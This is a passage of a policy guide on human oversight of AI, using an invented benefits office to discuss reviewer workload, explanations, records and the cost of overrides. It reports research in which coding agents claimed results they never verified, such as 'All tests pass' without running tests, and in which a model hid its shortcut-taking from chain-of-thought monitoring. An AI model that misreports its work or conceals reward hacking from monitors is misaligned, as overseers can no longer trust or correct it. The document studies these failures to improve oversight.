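Breaks fit within the 80% utilisation ceiling. A reviewer who spends 288 of the 360 minutes on cases could work in five sessions of just under an hour, with four ten-minute breaks between them. That leaves 32 minutes for discussing hard cases. If a manager used the breaks to clear a backlog, reviewers would be working above the ceiling without the office having openly raised it.

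Mackworth's results also support giving reviewers feedback, which takes less time than a break. When a senior colleague rechecks a sample of approved refusals and finds an error, the reviewer should hear about it within days. A general email reminder to stay vigilant is unlikely to help.

*Rotation.* Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. For long or high-stakes work, they also recommend dividing the oversight into shifts. They give no tested interval for either. Changing tasks too often wastes time, because a reviewer who returns to a half-read file must start again. The benefits office could therefore rotate people between sessions and never in the middle of a case. On a long agent task, the outgoing overseer would need time to tell the new one what the agent has done and what remains uncertain.

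*Parallel tasks.* Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. The EDPS checklist advises against doing other tasks while monitoring. A reviewer in a benefits office can easily avoid them by closing their email and letting someone else answer the phone. This is much harder for a developer who starts an agent in order to do other work. That developer should set aside time to review the agent's output rather than count glances between other tasks as supervision.

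*Fewer and more consequential requests.* Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent complete a logical unit of work before showing the user all the changes together, and setting limits within which it may act without asking. This should reduce habitual approval, and it makes dangerous requests more common among those a person sees. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the system handles 900 safe ones without asking, the person sees one dangerous request in 100. But if the system wrongly treats the dangerous request as safe, nobody sees it. The approach suits routine commands better than benefit refusals, since every refusal matters to the claimant.

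*Practice without the AI.* Reviewers could spend half a day every two weeks assessing claims from the original documents without seeing the system's recommendation. This would take 5% of their time, so the office would need 22 reviewers at work instead of 21. The office could compare these independent decisions with the system's to help estimate how often the system is wrong. Whether this is enough practice to preserve their skill is unknown.

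Mitchell and colleagues also advise people to record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation. The heart-sound trial, published three months later, found no benefit from this, so the benefits office should test it before requiring it for every case. An independent assessment takes time, and if it pushed the average review above ten minutes, the office would need still more reviewers.

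### Making the job worth doing well

Even a rested reviewer may stop trying if the work seems pointless. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, in which people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

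Participants felt better about approaches that used their judgment. Some used what they had learned about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. Others concentrated on grading borderline cases fairly. In the discussions afterwards, participants said they wanted to understand their role and responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully, and exchange views with colleagues and with the AI.

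Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, an existing theory of work design. In this theory, good work is stimulating, lets people master something, gives them some control, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. The benefits office could apply it by telling reviewers which kinds of claim the system often gets wrong and discussing difficult cases each week. It could also tell reviewers when a developer has fixed a fault they reported, so they know their report helped more than one claimant.

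The workshops showed what people wanted from the job, but not whether getting it would help them catch more errors. Preferences can also conflict with good oversight. Some participants liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but a benefits office that let its reviewers do this would neglect the claimants with the longest and most confusing files.

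## Giving reviewers access to the reasons for an output

A rested reviewer with ten minutes still needs something to compare the system's answer with. If the screen in the invented benefits office showed only "refuse", the reviewer would have to assess the claim from scratch. Most systems can show more. Some of this information helps people find errors, but some mainly makes the answer look convincing.

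### Four kinds of information

A reviewer may see the source evidence, the rule or factors that drove the output, a confidence score, or the system's own written account of why it produced the output. People call several of these "explanations", but they reveal different errors.

| What the reviewer sees | Example (invented) | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source evidence | The payslip behind the income figure | A misread figure, or another person's document | A wrong rule applied to correct facts |
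| Rule or factors | "Monthly income of €1,450 is above the €1,300 limit for one adult" | An outdated limit, or the wrong type of household | A wrong income figure |
| Confidence score | 94% | None in particular, though a low score is a reason to look harder | Any error the system is confident about |
| Written account | A paragraph arguing for refusal | Contradictions and gaps in the argument | Whatever the account omits or misstates |

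A refusal depends on both facts and a rule, so the reviewer needs to see both. A reviewer who saw only the rule could confirm that an income of 1,450 is over the limit of 1,300 without learning that the payslip belongs to someone else.

A confidence score is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 94% of refusals scored at 94% are correct. A refusal with that score would have about a 6% chance of being wrong, twice the office's average. Knowing this is useful, but the reviewer still has to find out what might be wrong. Gaube and colleagues say only that explanations and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight.

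The system's written account of its reasons is often the quickest to read, but it comes from the system the reviewer is checking. If the system has mistaken a stranger's payslip for the claimant's, its account will probably present the stranger's high income as the claimant's in fluent prose.

### Testing whether a record is good enough

An office can turn Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of capacity into a test of its records. A record is *reconstructable* if a competent person can work out from it, within the normal review time, what the output was based on and what would have changed it. To test this, the office gives the record to a second reviewer who has never seen the case, allows ten minutes, and asks them to explain both. The second reviewer may open anything the record links to, but may not ask the first reviewer or the developer for help.

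Suppose a record in a benefits office reads "Refused: income too high. Confidence 94%." A second reviewer can't tell which income the system counted, for which month, or against what limit, so they can't check the refusal. A better record would give the income as €1,450, link to the payslip on page 40 of the file, cite the €1,300 limit and the version of the rule, and note that an income below the limit would have led to an award. The reviewer could then check the refusal in a few minutes, and would probably notice that the payslip has the wrong name on it.

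The office can check the second answer by changing the income to €1,250 and rerunning the system. If the system still recommends refusal, income was not the only ground, and the record is misleading. This check matters most for systems that combine dozens of factors into a score, because a plausible stated reason may have had little influence on the result.

Passing the test means that the record gives a reviewer a fair chance of catching a mistake in the refusal. The refusal could still be wrong, and a busy reviewer could still miss the mistake. Testing 20 refusals would take a reviewer 200 minutes, so an office could easily do it before buying a system.

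### Records of what an agent did

The same test is much harder to pass when an AI agent has taken many actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions. A second reviewer with ten minutes would have about ten seconds for each action, so a complete log would fail the test.

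The agent's final report to the user is short enough to read but leaves out too much. The median report contained four claims, and the average report mentioned about one in 11 of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave an AI model each report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored an average of 0.20, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. The researchers told the model not to guess what a competent agent would have done, because a guess is not knowledge of what happened. Human readers might score higher by guessing.

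Any summary has to omit most actions. Reviewers should worry more that some reports claimed results that the log did not support. One read "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another described an upload of the agent's changes that does not appear in the log. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They deliberately drew these claims from different categories, so the proportion may not hold for all claims. Romanchuk and Bondar describe software that treats the text "tests: pass" as proof that someone ran the tests. Such software would also accept the false claim that all tests pass.

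Reports were also less reliable about the order of events when the agent had changed its plan. An agent's report tended to resemble its plan even when it had departed from that plan. A reviewer who reads only the report could therefore miss the departures that most need checking.

Several research tools are designed to make the full log usable. *AgentTrails* (2026) turns a chronological log into a graph showing which steps and files depended on which others, but its developers have not assessed it on very long logs. *Atlas* (2026) uses similar links to connect several views of the same run. In a trial of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs faster with a structured view than with an existing dashboard. Reviewers need to be able to look up what an agent did to find its errors, but answering a question about a run is easier than finding errors because the question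 tells people what to look for.

A record for an agent should therefore link each claim to the action behind it, and each claimed result to the action that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking results that no action verified. The record should also list the agent's assumptions. In one of the studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people asked an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would be cheaper than day tickets. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users did not notice the estimate.

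Suppose the benefits office used an agent to gather evidence, and after 59 steps the agent reported that a claimant had no children. The record would pass the test only if it showed which registers the agent searched and under which names. A second reviewer could then see that the agent had searched only under the claimant's married name, and that a match under an earlier name would have changed the result.

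### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right, as Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Justified or Just Convincing?* But when Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI, explanations made them less likely to accept wrong answers if the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

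Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, and made about 30% of them wrong. One group got the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third an explanation written by an AI model. The last two rows of the table are approximate and are derived from the accuracy and acceptance rates.

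| | Full article | Relevant paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per fact | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong facts caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct facts rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy and were about equally confident. But the people who read AI explanations missed more than half of the wrong facts. Their overall accuracy stayed high because most facts were correct and they rarely rejected a correct one. In the benefits office, where 97% of refusals are correct, missed errors would be even harder to detect from overall accuracy.

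The experiment was somewhat biased against explanations, because Irons and colleagues told the AI model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake. When a fact summarised several parts of an article, people with paragraphs were less accurate than people with the full article, though this difference could be due to chance. A reviewer should therefore be able to open the whole file from any extract.

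An explanation written by an AI model need not mislead people if it sticks to the evidence. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how each contributed to the verdict. People who got these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who got no explanations.

Better AI models don't necessarily give explanations that are easier to check. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then used AI models as judges to compare justifications from seven other models. The most accurate models tended to give the justifications that helped least in telling right answers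 from wrong ones, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing arguments. The AI judges agreed only moderately with the students, so the pattern may not hold for human reviewers.

Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting the justifications, but neither changing the style nor adding calibrated expressions of confidence helped. It did help to provide information from outside the original justification, such as an external fact-check or a comparison with other answers to the same problem.

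*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. Its 12 participants recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The study was small and used different tasks for each kind of summary, so the ranking is only suggestive.

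This research gives mixed support to the popular reading that explanations help mainly when they make checking an answer less work than redoing the task. The paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues fit that reading well, as does the assistant for debt cases mentioned earlier, which cited the relevant passages and made people both faster and more accurate. But judgments took the least effort with the AI explanations, and people caught the fewest errors with them. People found the most errors with the list of requirements and assumptions, even though it took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task against six and a half for the other two summaries.

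An explanation should therefore save reviewers the time they spend looking for evidence, but leave them to compare the evidence with the answer. Irons and colleagues draw a similar distinction between automating the search for information and automating the decision. Automating the search suits benefit refusals because most of the facts are on file. If the system instead predicted whether a claimant would find work within six months, no document could show that the prediction was wrong, and faster access to the file would help much less.

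### What a faster review gains

Suppose the benefits office links every figure on the reviewer's screen to the page it came from. Opening the evidence takes half a minute instead of two minutes, and comparing it with the system's grounds takes three and a half minutes instead of five. The average review falls from ten minutes to seven. At the 80% utilisation ceiling, the original ten reviewers could handle 2,880 / 7, or 411, cases a day instead of 288. To review all 600 cases, the office would need 15 people at work instead of 21.

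This gain is real only if reviewers still catch as many errors. It would not be real if the office instead gave reviewers an AI summary that also cut the average to seven minutes, but the catch rate fell.

| Invented setting | Reviewers needed | Catch rate | Wrong refusals missed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, no links | 21 | 80% | 3.6 |
| Seven minutes, linked documents | 15 | 80% | 3.6 |
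| Seven minutes, AI summary | 15 | 56% | 7.9 |

At a catch rate of 56%, reviewers find the same number of errors per hour as before, because the time per case and the catch rate have both fallen by 30%. The office would handle more cases per hour only by checking each one less well. It could have got much the same result by telling reviewers to work faster without the summary. At a rate between 56% and 80%, reviewers would find more errors per hour than before, but each claimant would have less protection than promised in the specification.

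In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with AI explanations took about 45% less time than people with the full article but caught about 45% fewer wrong facts. People with relevant paragraphs took 28% less time and caught at least as many wrong facts as people with the full article.

But people with paragraphs also rejected more correct facts, 16% instead of 9%. In the benefits office, each additional percentage point of wrong reversals means about six more mistakes a day, so a seven-point rise would add about 40. Professionals with complete files might not make these mistakes, but the office should measure both rates with and without the links before it reduces its staff. A drop in the average review time could mean that the tool is better or only that it is more persuasive.

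### Why a model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text may not fully explain why a system recommended a refusal, because the model generates it as it does any other text and can omit things that influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported this problem.

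Google found that training can make the omissions worse. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a small existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked at how the model wrote about shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts by the end of the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

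In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. The figures show how a company could make its model's reasoning look better while making it less informative, but not how often Gemini's reasoning omits a shortcut in ordinary use, because the run was not part of any model Google released.

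Suppose that one output in 20 involves a shortcut and that the reasoning never mentions a shortcut the model did not take. At the start of Google's run, about 0.6% of outputs whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would still involve one. At the end, about 1.9% would, so a reviewer who assumed that these outputs involved no shortcut would be wrong about three times as often.

Written reasoning can still be valuable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Models may also be less able to leave out reasoning that they need. In a replication across 11 models, Dhoot found that the models often used simple hints without acknowledging them, but seldom did so with complex hints that required computation. A reviewer should investigate anything improper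 that a model's reasoning mentions, and should check the documents even when it mentions nothing improper.

The evidence may become weaker as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". It adds that OpenAI's Astra model can do more without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it writes. A model update could make reviews based on the chain of thought less effective, even though the screen looks the same.

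Customers may not get the full text of a model's reasoning. By late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving customers summaries of their main models' reasoning, whereas people who ran downloadable models such as DeepSeek's R1 could read all of it. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, most of which used Claude Code, only 11.5% contained any text labelled as thinking. The median length was 40 characters, which they consider consistent with summaries. This can change with each model, so the office should ask its supplier whether it will receive the original reasoning or a summary, and whether it may store what it receives.

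### What the law requires offices to record and explain

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs but mostly doesn't specify what the logs must contain. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the human oversight duties.

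A benefits system could log the time of every recommendation and still leave a reviewer unable to work out the reason for any of them. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the logs if a claimant can appeal later than that. The office should set its own retention period to cover appeals, within the limits of data protection law.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so an office can't avoid it by having a reviewer approve each refusal. It applies only where other EU law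 does not already provide such a right.

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, which the EU's Court of Justice clarified in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. This is close to the second question in the reconstructability test.

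If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A benefits office that buys its system from a supplier should therefore make sure the contract lets it obtain this information.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published more detailed draft guidelines in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an explanation of an individual decision should cover the personal data used, the weight of each factor, and intermediate results such as scores. The regulator recommends giving a short overview first and further detail to those who want it. It also advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found unclear. The guidelines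 concern fully automated decisions, but the same layered format would suit a reviewer who has ten minutes.

A claimant needs an explanation to decide whether to appeal, and a reviewer needs one to find any error before the letter goes out. One record can supply both explanations. For each refusal, the benefits office could store the documents and figures the system used, the rule and its version, the version of the system, and any score. It should also store what the reviewer opened and changed, which an auditor will need. The office has to save all this at the time of the decision, because the supplier may be unable to reproduce the original result after updating its model.

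## Setting the cost of overriding the system

If overriding a refusal is more trouble than approving it, a reviewer who is unsure or behind schedule has a reason to let it stand, even if they suspect it is wrong, have a good record on the screen and have the legal authority to change it.

### What an override costs the reviewer

The table lists five costs that a reviewer might face in the invented benefits office.

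| Cost | If the reviewer overrides | If the reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Extra minutes | Correct the facts, rerun the system and check the new award | None |
| Written justification | Explain the decision in sentences that a manager may read | None |
| Supervisor's consent | Find the supervisor and argue the case | None |
| Missed target | Fall one or two cases behind for the day | The case counts at once |
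| Blame | Answer personally for a payment that proves wrong | Share the blame with the system, if anyone notices the error |

Approving carries some risk, since Elish's cases show that the nearest person can take the blame for a machine's mistake. But that risk is distant, while the extra work of an override starts immediately. An office has a financial reason to look for wrong payments, but a wrong refusal may come to light only if the claimant appeals.

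### When a reviewer will override

To see how these costs affect decisions, the office can express them all in minutes. The total is the override cost, c. If p is the probability that the system is wrong, and V is the number of minutes the reviewer would give up to prevent the error, the reviewer overrides when:

p × V > c, or p > c / V

Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office would spend 60 minutes to spare someone a wrong refusal, and an override takes 15 minutes longer than an approval. The reviewer overrides when they think the probability of an error is above 15 / 60, or 25%. If the office also requires a supervisor's consent, which takes another 30 minutes to get, the threshold rises to 45 / 60, or 75%. The reviewer would then approve a refusal even if they thought it was twice as likely to be wrong as right.

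The consent rule raises the amount of evidence a reviewer needs to override a refusal. Only 3% of refusals are wrong, so a reviewer starts each file with good reason to think the system is right. To raise the probability of an error to the 25% needed without the rule, they must find evidence that is about 11 times as common among wrong refusals as among correct ones. Reaching the 75% needed with the rule takes evidence that is 97 times as common. A payslip with an unfamiliar surname might be 20 times as common, since it sometimes shows that the claimant has married, though it often belongs to someone else. That would raise the probability of an error to 38%, which is enough for an override without the rule but not with it.

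If the override cost exceeded 60 minutes, the threshold would be above 100%, and the reviewer would approve even a refusal they knew was wrong. A credible threat of dismissal could easily have this effect.

The model is a simplification, since reviewers don't work out probabilities and fear doesn't convert neatly into minutes. It is still useful because it shows that an office can change reviewers' decisions without changing their skill, time per case or formal powers. It also shows that V matters as much as c. A reviewer who never learns what happens to claimants might come to value a prevented error at 30 minutes instead of 60, which would double the threshold.

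### Making approvals cost more

An office could also reduce the difference by making approvals more demanding. If reviewers had to spend five minutes writing reasons for each approval, an override would take only ten minutes longer than an approval, and the threshold would fall from 25% to 17%.

But the average review would then take about 15 minutes instead of ten. The original ten reviewers could check about 190 cases a day instead of 288, and reviewing all 600 cases would take 32 people instead of 21.

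The office could reach the same threshold, and save time, by cutting five minutes from each override instead of adding five minutes to each approval. Reviewers who just meet the specification make about 20 overrides and 580 approvals a day, so the longer approvals would add about 2,900 minutes a day. To shorten overrides, the office could, for example, have the reviewer select the document or rule that contradicts the refusal and have the form fill in the rest from the file.

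Written reasons for approvals could also make reviewers think harder, and they would give an auditor something to read. But reviewers could end up pasting in stock phrases, which would take time and show little. The office could try written reasons on a small share of cases and see whether the catch rate rises before it hires 11 more people.

### Pressure to follow an algorithm at naviHealth

A lawsuit in the United States alleges much stronger pressure to follow an algorithm. The health insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to the plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024), the company set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projection. Futurism reported that the target was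 3% in 2022 and that the company narrowed it in 2023.

1% of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which describes the investigation by the news site STAT that uncovered the target, calls it an overall target. If it applied to an average, a case manager could extend one patient's stay but would have to shorten others to compensate.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. It told STAT that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage determinations, as Kelly reported in *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. It has also said that physicians make the final decision on denials. But according to an article in the AI Incident Database, those physicians review recommendations from case managers who are themselves subject to the 1% target. A physician with full authority could therefore receive a recommendation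 that the target had already influenced.

Wrong denials may also have had few consequences for staff. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, recounts the complaint's allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that about 90% of the denials they challenged were overturned. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not the algorithm's error rate. If the 0.2% is right, staff who issued 1,000 denials would hear of only about two appeals.

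No court had decided by late September 2026 whether the allegations were true. The judge had dismissed several state-law claims but let two contract claims proceed. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), these depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its statement that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The order, dated 9 March, requires the company to produce records since November 2017 of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the staff who make recommendations on this kind of care. UnitedHealth had objected to another request as based on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations, and the court put off deciding whether it does.

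The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that on 1 September the court allowed the company to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The case shows that a court can treat targets and disciplinary records as relevant to who really made a decision, though it has so far proved nothing about how staff behaved.

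### Polish clerks who rarely changed a result

Polish job centres provide better evidence that staff may leave a system's results alone even when they dislike the system. From 2014 to 2019, software there used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile, about 30% of the total, got little help in practice. Clerks could reject the software's choice of profile, but they had to give a justification only if they did.

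Clerks changed fewer than 4% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics that put the share at just under 1%, and explains that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Clerks rarely overrode the system even though, in an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks were reluctant to overrule a system they criticised. They found that policy and organisational factors contributed to this reluctance, and that clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it, for example by adjusting the answers they entered.

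Such workarounds may help the person at the desk, but they hide errors. If a benefits reviewer changed an income figure to get the award they thought was right, the record would show an approval based on false data, and the developer would never learn that the system had failed. Making the system hard to override can therefore corrupt the information an office needs to repair it, even when reviewers protect individual claimants.

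*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later article on the Polish system, identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shape oversight by frontline staff. This suggests that training clerks to distrust the computer would have achieved little on its own. The Polish evidence cannot separate the effect of lack of time from that of fear, since clerks faced both.

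Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a law passed by parliament should have set out which data the profiling system could use, and the government abolished the system the following year. The Tribunal did not base its ruling on whether clerks could realistically overrule the computer.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

These cases might suggest that overriding should cost nothing. In the simple model, however, a reviewer with no override cost would reverse a refusal on the slightest suspicion, because the model ignores the harm of reversing a correct one. If the reviewer would give up W minutes to avoid a wrong reversal, the threshold becomes:

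p > (c + W) / (V + W)

Suppose W is 30 minutes, half the value of preventing a wrong refusal. If overriding took no time, the reviewer would override whenever the probability that the refusal was wrong exceeded 30 / 90, or 33%. If it took 15 minutes, the threshold would be 50%, and if it took 45 minutes, 83%. A reviewer who cares about both kinds of mistake does not need paperwork as a deterrent, and it only makes them more likely to leave errors uncorrected.

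That reasoning assumes that reviewers judge the probabilities fairly, and they may not. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes an experiment in which participants overrode algorithmic advice when evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. A benefits reviewer with such a bias might question a doubtful refusal for one claimant and accept an equally doubtful one for another. Even if every override were correct, the office would correct errors more often for some groups than for others.

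Reviewers can also overrule a system that is more accurate than they are. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* concludes that human involvement tends to reduce the accuracy of AI-based decisions, and gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or no, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, and the doctors override it whenever they disagree, then in 100 cases they would correct eight of its ten errors but overturn 18 of its 90 correct answers. Accuracy would be 80%, the same as if the doctors had worked without the system.

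Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that seeing AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but that having contextual information unavailable to the AI did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two can overlap. The paper concludes that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person alone or the AI alone than to a person with AI assistance.

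A benefits office may not have that choice, because the law can require a person to be involved. But it can encourage overrides based on something the system missed or misread, such as a payslip in the wrong name. A reviewer's impression that a claimant is honest is a weaker reason to override and leaves more room for bias.

People can also override too rarely when doing so takes little effort. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to reconsider a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in another, where it deserved 2. Teachers were randomly told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. They had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, and they could change the mark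 by entering a new one.

| Average distance from the correct mark | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the distance for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.50. The difference for lenient marks could easily be due to chance. Teachers therefore left more of a harsh error uncorrected when they thought it came from AI, although they lost nothing by correcting it.

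The experiment suggests that people defer to AI too readily, and it doesn't support the worry that they will reject it too readily if overriding is easy. A wrong refusal is a harsh error, like an AI mark that is too low. But each teacher marked only one exercise, in a survey with no real grade at stake, and the list made the correct mark unusually easy to work out. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to harsh AI marks because they saw the system as competent and responsible. This explanation is tentative because the researchers asked about these perceptions only after the teachers had chosen a mark.

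Making it easier to override the system removes one obstacle, but it does not ensure that reviewers use that power well. The office also has to find out which overrides were right and which errors reviewers did not correct.

### Settings for the benefits office

A target should not penalise reviewers for the time an override takes. If a review takes ten minutes on average and an override adds 15, an overridden refusal takes about 25 minutes. The office could count it as two and a half cases towards a reviewer's daily quota of 29, much as laboratories weight slides that need a full examination. The 20 or so overrides a day would add about 300 minutes of work. If the timed trial left this time out, the office needs roughly one more reviewer. The office should also not set a target for how often reviewers agree with the system.

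Some reviewers might exploit the weighting by overriding easy cases to reach their quota sooner. The office could discourage this by requiring each override to cite a document or rule and having a senior colleague recheck a sample. This would take less effort than requiring a supervisor's consent for every override. If the office wants consent for unusually large awards, a supervisor should be available within minutes, and the waiting time should not count against the reviewer.

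Protection from reprisal has to cover honest mistakes. Reviewers who just meet the specification make about 14 correct overrides and six wrong ones each day. Disciplining them for every wrong override would punish them for doing the job as the office defined it. The office could state in writing that nobody will lose pay, shifts or a contract for an override made in good faith and supported with evidence. Someone outside the operations department should decide disciplinary cases about overrides, because operations managers have an interest in clearing the queue.

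The law in a few countries offers some support for protecting reviewers. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that oversee AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). Dismissing a reviewer for overriding a system arguably obstructs such a mechanism, but the ban does not explicitly protect reviewers' jobs. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the system. An office that wants to protect its reviewers should therefore write the protection into its own rules.

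Reviewers also need a way to stop a fault that affects many cases. If the system misread a new type of payslip in 50 files, correcting them one by one would take 750 extra minutes, more than two days of one reviewer's time. The office's specification lets only a senior colleague pause the system, and requiring a reviewer to prove the fault first would add another large obstacle. The office could let any reviewer hold all refusals of one type for up to two hours while the senior colleague decides whether to pause the whole system. Delaying some decisions slightly by mistake would be less harmful than missing a fault that could leave dozens of people without money.

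Reviewers should learn whether their past overrides were right. If the office checked only overrides, approving would remain the safer choice, so reviewers should also get feedback on the approvals that a senior colleague rechecks. The person who rechecks a case should not know what the first reviewer decided, because it could influence their own decision.

The office should not use these results to rank reviewers too soon. A reviewer makes about one override a day, or 20 in a month. Someone whose overrides are right 70% of the time in the long run could score from 50% to 90% in a given month by chance. Together, the reviewers make about 400 overrides a month, enough to show which kinds of override usually prove wrong. To detect bias, the office would also have to compare the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct for different groups of claimants, and include in each group's total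 the wrong refusals that only the rechecks found.

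## What to do when there are more cases than people can review

The system in the invented benefits office recommends 600 refusals a day, and the ten reviewers can properly check only 288. The office can hire more reviewers, reduce the number of cases, check only some of them, or change what it promises claimants. It can also leave things as they are, but then nine people a day go without a benefit they are entitled to.

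| Option (invented figures) | Wrong refusals caught each day | People refused without review each day | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush all 600 | 9 of 18 | 0 | Half of the wrongly refused people |
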